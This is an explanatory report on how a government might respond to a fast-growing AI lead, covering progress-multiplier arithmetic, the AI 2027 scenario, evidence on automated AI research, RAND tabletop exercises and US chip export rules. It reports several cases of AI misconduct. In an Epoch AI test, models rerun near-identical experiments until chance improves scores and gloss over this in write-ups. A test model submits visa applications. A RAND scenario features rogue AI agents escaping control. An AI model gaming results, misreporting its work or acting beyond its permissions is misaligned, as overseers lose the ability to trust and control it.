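# How a government would respond to a rapid AI capability lead: contingency plans, chip export controls and secrecy measures

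## What a rapid AI lead is and why a government would act on it

A capability lead is how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. If a Chinese company releases a model in July that performs about as well as one an American company released in January, the American lead is six months. The United States is currently ahead, and China is its closest rival. Most frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models, are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. American companies also own most of the world's compute, the specialised chips in data centres that train and run AI models.

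A few months' lead ordinarily gives a company some extra sales until competitors catch up. It becomes a security matter because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the coding, experiments and design work that produce better AI systems. If AI makes that work much faster, the leader can use its better AI to widen a small lead quickly, perhaps into a military advantage that the follower has no time to counter. The leading country's government then has reasons to protect the lead. It can restrict chip sales, control who uses the models, disconnect laboratories from the internet, monitor their staff or take charge of data centres. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how fast a lead could grow.

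### How AI speeds up AI research

AI research consists mostly of experiments. A researcher who suspects that a change in the training method will help writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the result looks good, the researcher tries again at a larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems now have some part in every stage. They write much of the code, and in limited tests they have been better than human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher.

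AI that does AI research differs from other labour-saving tools because the research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that a software improvement can go back into the research process almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years to design and manufacture. The paper also estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), and models working on research tasks of up to eight hours used about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, and the estimate assumes AI systems that are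 as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

Twenty million researchers would not make research thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for experiments to finish. Forecasters therefore measure the net effect with the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more ability out of the same compute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, with which a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. Because the multiplier includes the time that experiments take, a company whose programmers write code ten times faster may still have a multiplier of 2.

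### The August 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* also contains the most explicit statement of the policy problem. It is a month-by-month projection by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. By August OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 25. DeepCent, with the stolen model and much less compute, has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind.

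At this point the White House intervenes. When AI gave only a twofold or threefold speed-up, officials could think of it as a good personal assistant. Now they ask whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare would leave an opponent defenceless, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They tighten chip export restrictions and order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. They also wiretap its employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. To build goodwill, officials give the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to some isolated copies of a model.

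The White House also draws up plans that it does not yet carry out. One would give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies. The Pentagon prepares another to attack data centres in China. A smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI system escapes human control, and diplomats outline an arms control treaty that few of their colleagues favour. The administration knows that the public dislikes AI. It offers job training and unemployment insurance but continues, because it believes the alternative is to lose to China.

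None of this has happened, and the five authors present it as one possible future among many. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. At publication, 2027 was the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later.

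Those dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project, the scenario authors' organisation, now tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update found that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The later update also acknowledges that the scenario was wrong to predict that the Chinese government would merge its AI companies' research by mid-2026, as there is no sign that it did. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

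### The arithmetic of a lead

With a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one calendar month, while DeepCent makes 10. The gap therefore grows by 15 months of ordinary progress each calendar month. After three months it has grown by 45, nearly four years of research at the old pace.

The starting gap is also larger than it sounds. DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain was already moving at ten times the ordinary pace or faster during those months, so the gap is at least 20 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent, at its own multiplier of 10, needs two months to cover that distance. One month later, the gap is 35 months of ordinary progress and DeepCent needs three and a half months to cover it. Two months after that, the gap is 65 and DeepCent needs six and a half. If DeepCent instead matched OpenBrain's multiplier, it would stay two calendar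 months behind, but each of those months would now hold 25 times as much progress as an ordinary month. A lead that looked unimportant in 2024 could therefore alarm a defence ministry later without getting any longer.

The calculation leaves out several factors, starting with compute. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and AI researchers do not make chip factories run faster. Multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by 10 therefore multiplies overall progress by only about five, and multiplying it by 25 gives about 13. In the latter case, the overall gap widens by seven or eight months a month, half the headline figure. Experiments also need compute. Later in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a model, each thinking at 50 times human speed, raise the pace of algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because OpenBrain lacks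 the chips to test all their ideas.

Returns also diminish, as the easy discoveries come first. Chan, Winter and colleagues write the growth of software quality, *A*, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where *E* is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The outcome then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, progress accelerates; if it is below 1, progress fades.

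The ratio r also affects whether a lead grows or shrinks. In this model, two countries with equal compute would follow the same curve, a fixed number of months apart. The gap in their abilities would grow if r is above 1, because the curve steepens, and shrink if r is below 1, because the curve flattens.

Historical data from three subfields of AI research yield central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress runs ten times faster after about 17 months. A cautious official might not rely on these numbers, for reasons the paper itself gives. Two of the three 90% intervals reach well below 1, and the data come from years in which compute was also growing fast, which would inflate the estimates of r. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's initial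 training, would make the estimates too low.

Even a high r has to fall eventually, because algorithms run into physical and computational limits. If a line of improvement has ten years of ordinary research left, a leader with a multiplier of 25 exhausts it in about five months, and a rival with a multiplier of 10 exhausts it in a year. The lead is then large for about half a year before it shrinks.

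Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, can also leak. They are often simple enough to pass on in conversation, and a rival that learns one doesn't have to do the research itself. In the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind in August largely because it has stolen so much.

Months of algorithmic progress also do not measure military power. Chan, Winter and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace. They also list reasons why it might not. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, new weapons would still need physical experiments and supply chains, and some gains would favour defence.

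### Where things stand in late 2026

American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. AI Futures Project cites this figure and notes that it is close to the six months in its scenario. In cybersecurity, the field that worries defence officials most, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about as well as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download, and the strongest come from China. Frontier laboratories use unreleased models internally, so both comparisons probably understate the American lead unless Chinese companies hold back as much.

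Estimates of AI's share of research work depend on what is counted. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures collected by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Code is the easiest part to hand over, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was lower, at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

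OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They completed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers seldom gave them high-level planning, as Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

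None of these figures is a progress multiplier. The closest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

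The caveats are serious. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model estimated their own productivity gain at around twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A frontier laboratory therefore already believes that a written description of its methods could help a competitor.

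The lead grows much more slowly with the real figure than in the scenario. If Anthropic moves at 1.9 times the old pace and a Chinese rival gets no speed-up, the gap grows by 0.9 months each month, and a seven-month lead takes about eight months to double. Chinese laboratories also use AI for coding, so the true rate is presumably lower. Ordinary policy can keep up with that rate but could not keep up with the scenario's 15 months each month. The practical dispute is over how soon, if ever, the lead will grow that fast.

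### Whether the acceleration will continue

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, now thinks 2027 is the most likely year for an AI system to become able to train its own successor. In May 2026 he had given that year a 30% chance. He changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, a test of research judgement that Exame describes in *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). Twenty models proposed experiments for eight set problems, and the researchers compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human specialists. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, matched the human result with less than half the experimental compute, and efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

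In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi interprets METR's report to mean that the world is several months ahead of the Kokotajlo scenario, in which the pace doubles around January 2027. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

Tests of whole research projects point the other way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by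 reusing older ideas, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and glossed over this in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human paper from their training data still failed to match the human method fully. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago, but inventing new techniques is the step that a multiplier of 10 would require.

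*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports a similar result. The newsletter's researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The people who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, never changed course and left more than half their budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but this does not explain the unspent budget.

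Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in everyday use inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI can reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the 2025 scenario or benchmark trends would predict. TasteVal reports that the models' final performance, as opposed to their compute efficiency, doubled only about every 14.6 months.

Better models may well cure poor judgement. Slow or expensive experiments are a harder obstacle, and the evidence on them is thin. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that software improvements alone cannot produce runaway progress if the compute needed for experiments grows in step with the largest training runs. They might if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to settle the question, and the answer affects what a government should guard.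 If experiments need ever more compute, the country with more chips can test more ideas, and its lead rests on hardware that it can count and withhold. If small experiments are enough, the lead rests on methods that an employee could explain to someone else in conversation.

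## Contingency planning: who prepares and what the exercises found

A government may have to act before anyone knows whether its lead rests on chips or on methods. A contingency plan is meant to save time by setting out in advance what the government would do in either case. Such a plan has four parts: the event that puts it into effect (the trigger), the official who must then act (the owner), a law that permits the action (the legal authority), and the action itself, prepared in enough detail for staff to carry it out.

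Officials might want a plan for blocking foreign users from a model that has begun to speed up AI research. The trigger could be a finding by independent evaluators that a laboratory's algorithmic progress has reached five times the ordinary pace. The secretary of commerce could be responsible for the plan. Lawyers would check beforehand whether existing export law covers the case, and staff would draft the order with the company's name left blank. Without this preparation, the same people would have to do the work while the lead was growing.

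Governments could instead pass laws now. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit that studies public policy, doubt that this can be the main response, because the effects of very advanced AI could be so large and are so hard to foresee. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), they expect US policy to develop mostly through crises, and think a government can at least prepare for those. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, adds a political reason to prepare. If AI causes serious disruption and no one has a considered response ready, a backlash may lead to badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

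### Judging whether a breakthrough is real

A trigger is useful only if officials can tell whether it has occurred. They will probably first hear of a breakthrough from someone with an interest in what they believe. A company can gain public money or cheap electricity by exaggerating its progress, or avoid restrictions by playing it down. An intelligence service may learn the budget and deadline of a rival state's programme without learning whether its methods work.

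Companies and officials usually call the breakthrough artificial general intelligence (AGI), which makes matters worse because, as Smith and colleagues point out, people define the term differently. Some mean AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others mean AI that can quickly go on to reach superhuman ability. A company could honestly announce AGI in the first sense even if no one had achieved it in the second. A trigger based on a measured quantity, such as the progress multiplier, avoids this disagreement over definitions.

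Measuring takes time, however. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's cooperation, and no American evaluator will get that kind of access to a Chinese laboratory. In eleven weeks, a lead would grow by at most a little over two months at the pace METR found, but by more than three years of ordinary progress at the August 2027 rate in *AI 2027*.

A quick check of a breakthrough claim is possible but would often mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that one claim in ten is true, and that a fast technical review confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 claims, the review would confirm 9 true ones and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the confirmed claims would be false. A second, independent review with the same error rates would leave about eight true claims and fewer than four false ones. This is much more reliable, but the government would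 have to wait for both reviews.

A good plan therefore has several triggers. Weak evidence could trigger steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as sending in more evaluators or inspecting a laboratory's security. Officials would reserve drastic steps, such as taking over data centres, for stronger evidence. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies a similar idea to calls for slowing AI development. If a slowdown becomes necessary, the paper recommends specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to respond if they pass one.

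All this assumes that the government employs or can borrow people who can do the checking. Players in one of RAND's exercises observed that most AI experts work in private companies, so the government would probably need the laboratories' help to analyse a dangerous model. Relying on that help may be acceptable when the model belongs to an attacker, but it is much less so when the government needs to know whether the laboratory itself is telling the truth.

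### What the White House has prepared

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gathered officials from several agencies for a planning exercise run from the White House Situation Room. They considered how an AI arms race with China might unfold and how the federal government would respond. The possibilities included trade wars, real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI, according to a January 2026 interview in The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

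The details and results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exercise produced plans or only discussion. The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports Sullivan's admission that the exercise did not allow for a rollback of chip export controls. The Biden administration imposed tight controls on sales of advanced chips to China, and President Trump later reversed the policy. The planners had considered what China might do, and war, but assumed that their own government would keep the export controls, its main instrument.

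The Trump administration's planning body is the Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It is meant to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the members.

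The Force has 120 days to report from the 15 October meeting at which it adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

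The Force's most practical project is a warning system. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, citing a White House summary, reports that the Force plans to develop ways for laboratories to notify the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, is in charge of building the system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification.

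The Force has since turned to company controls. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord that AI executives had signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. Each company is also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

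These measures are a start on preparing for a rapid lead. The president now has a named official who is responsible for AI and also oversees the intelligence agencies. The warning system could become a trigger for a government response, but the notifications described so far cover incidents such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, not a sudden fivefold increase in the speed of a laboratory's research. Legal authority is even less developed. The accord is voluntary, and participants at the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, although the charter reportedly includes the question of whether notification should become a legal duty.

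The Force recognises the problem of verification. Scott Kupor, the vice chair from the personnel office, has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their safety work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors report to company boards and that officials keep the ability to check compliance themselves. An auditor who examines safety controls will not necessarily measure how fast a company's research is going, but would at least already have access to the company.

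Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Sullivan's experience suggests that durability matters, since a later president can drop any plan that depends on the White House alone.

### How RAND's exercises work

RAND has published far more about its exercises than any government has about its own. Its "Day After AGI" series simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. Between ten and sixteen people play the members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat each scenario with different people.

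Smith and colleagues describe an exercise set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis. The players discuss what it means, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do the same. At the end, they look back at their first decisions, and some groups also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

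Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts then use the notes to identify the judgements that the players' recommendations depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, that someone ought to write. The analysts do not score the players or declare a winning strategy.

By October 2025 RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. This comes to about 13 players a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

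### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a race for a lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, claiming that one of its systems has crossed the threshold to AGI.

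Players therefore had two claims to verify. China's 12-month deadline implied a technical claim that money could remove the remaining obstacles. The American company made its claim openly when it asked for help. The players wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to establish a way of working with the companies before the technology became more powerful.

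The players also debated what was holding the companies back but could not settle the question, and outsiders cannot settle it today either. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These recommendations rest on the assumption that more resources would speed up progress. If the obstacle were instead a missing idea, the government could spend heavily without lengthening its lead much.

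The players disagreed most sharply about first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching AGI before anyone else, and about how exactly the United States would suffer if China got there first. Some thought the advantage would be large and lasting. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discusses a strong form of this belief, in which AGI is a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive strategic advantage merely by existing. Other players were less sure, and the group wanted a way to find out quickly whether the advantage would last.

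Whether players believed in a first-mover advantage affected nearly everything else. Players who did recommended more aggressive responses, which the government could carry out in time only by bypassing its normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. How much time people thought they had depended on what they understood AGI to be.

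Players also disagreed about how much weight to give safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with China.

A simple calculation shows how people with the same information could come to opposite conclusions. Let *B* be the benefit of being first and *C* the cost of a catastrophe. If racing raises the chance of being first by *p* and the chance of a catastrophe by *q*, then racing is worthwhile when

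p · B > q · C

Officials can agree on the odds and still disagree about racing, because they value being first differently. If racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being first and 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe is less than ten times as bad as being first is good. An official who thinks being first would secure American power for decades may well accept that risk. One who expects China to catch up within six months sees much less benefit in being first and rejects it.

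RAND has also published a mathematical model of the race in which states weigh the same two things, the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risk. Perception matters in both cases because a government acts on what it believes about the advantage, and it has to form that belief before anyone has seen AGI.

The sessions do not prove that these beliefs caused the recommendations. Players might have accepted or doubted the first-mover argument according to whether they already favoured confrontation or negotiation with China. Still, if a real Principals Committee divides along the same lines, a briefing on how tough to be with China will not bring its members together. They would need evidence on how long an AI advantage lasts, which depends on factors such as how quickly research gets harder and how easily a rival can steal methods. Analysts could start collecting that evidence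 now.

### A crisis in which the rival may be needed

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, guarding a lead could be the wrong priority. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

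RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025. In the first turn, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while also asking for its close cooperation.

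Players in all four sessions therefore suggested investing in the ability to analyse AI-enabled attacks and trace their source. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Many thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if the AI had spread as widely as the scenario described. They expected to have much influence only at the preparation stage.

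A government with an AI lead may protect its methods by severing technical contacts with China, but officials might need those contacts to stop an AI that threatens both countries. A contingency plan could keep a channel open for emergencies even as the government cuts other links.

A later RAND exercise dealt with biological risk. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities the exercise suggested, including proliferation monitoring, better biological early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

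### How much the games can show

Most of the players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions were not the people who would decide. Smith and colleagues count 50 players, of whom seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied by session. Eleven of the twelve players in the third were analysts, whereas everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

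Despite that variation, the wish for faster attribution came up in every session, so it does not seem peculiar to either analysts or officials. The sessions are weaker evidence of what a president's advisers would actually choose, because players lose nothing if they recommend a war and have no department to protect or election to win.

A more serious problem is that the way a scenario is written decides much of the result. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity, and the players concluded that identifying the attacker was essential. Two Moonshots had a company make an unverified claim, and the players asked for a means of verification. Neither conclusion is wrong, but both were likely from the start. The scenario writers also drafted the courses of action that the fictional staffs presented, and players with two hours will probably spend most of that time on those. The players'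 disagreements, such as the split over first-mover advantage, are more informative because they were not written into the scenarios.

Sudden crises also suit the format better than gradual change. A two-turn game starts after a dramatic event, so the players know they are in an emergency. A lead that grows by a few weeks each month may never produce such an event. Officials could receive a series of reports, each only slightly more worrying than the last, and never call the meeting that is built into the game.

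RAND's players must also assume that technology and politics are much as they are today, except for changes written into the scenario. Sullivan's exercise had a similar weakness, which a change in American policy soon exposed. Future exercises could include a scenario in which a new administration has abandoned the relevant controls or Congress has refused to fund them.

RAND acknowledges some of these limits. Its analysts changed the scenario slightly between sessions, and they plan to run many more sessions before judging which policies are best. Donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent supporters of work on AI risk, helped fund the research. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but the choice of questions may still reflect the interests of those who fund and conduct such work.

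Governments can avoid the need for stand-in players by taking part themselves. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. People from government, academia and business worked through scenarios in smaller groups, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that exercise. A full day allows more thorough discussion than RAND's two hours. Unlike the United States, Canada would mostly be reacting to other countries' decisions in a race between Washington and Beijing. An American plan that depends on allied cooperation ought to take account of how allies expect to react.

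### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Each of these exercises assumes a particular scenario, and the real crisis will probably unfold differently. Defence ministries have long used capability-based planning to rely less on prediction. Planners list what the government would need to be able to do across many possible futures, rate how well it can do each today, and spend money on the worst gaps.

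A scenario plan might specify what the president should do if China announces a $200 billion AI programme. A capability plan would assess whether the government can verify a technical claim within two weeks. That assessment remains useful if the programme turns out to be secret or the claim comes from a company in California.

The two methods work well together because games help identify which capabilities belong on the list. A capability needed in several unrelated scenarios is a safer investment than one needed in only one. Rapid technical analysis of AI systems is an example, since players asked for it both in a scenario where a company claimed AGI and in one where an unknown attacker struck Los Angeles. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made proposals on state capacity and intelligence collection that would be useful in either case.

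A weakness of capability-based planning is that someone must rate each capability. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues reported that a pilot of the method for AI had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. With four fifths unrated, a planner cannot tell where the worst gaps are. Planners must also still make assumptions about the future threat to decide how much of a capability is enough. Taking two weeks to verify a claim may be quick enough when AI research runs at twice its old speed, but far too slow at 25 times.

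The United States can already deny a rival the chips needed for AI research, a capability that would be on any such list and that it has used for years.

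## Chip export controls: how the rules work and how they can be tightened

American chip controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the detailed rules and handles licence applications. It usually requires the seller to get an export licence, permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer, and seldom bans a sale outright. The government can therefore tighten the controls by requiring licences for more transactions or by refusing more of the applications it already receives, which is quicker because it doesn't require a new rule.

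### From a chip to a licence decision

A seller first works out how powerful the chip is. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here *M* is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula contains a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the TPP by quoting the speed at a different precision.

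The controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover some weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips.

The seller then looks at the destination and the buyer. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They also cover foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in those places. Selling to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, requires a licence just as selling to its parent does. BIS confirmed this in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies and organisations, and sellers need a licence to send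 them many goods that others could buy freely.

If an export needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives an unusually good reason, and many companies do not bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may approve or refuse it. A government can therefore change what a rival receives by changing the review policy, even if the same chips still need a licence.

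Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even to a product with no American parts, if an American-designed machine made it. A covered chip also remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

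Sellers must also find out who their customers are. Many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. A seller who notices a warning sign, such as a new trading company ordering thousands of chips, has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. They applied to China as a whole. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes commercial AI technology available to its armed forces and means that controls on military buyers alone would not work.

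The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally in China. In October 2023, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one based on performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch goods on their way to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting chips just below the new limits.

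In December 2024, BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to many more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 companies and organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports.

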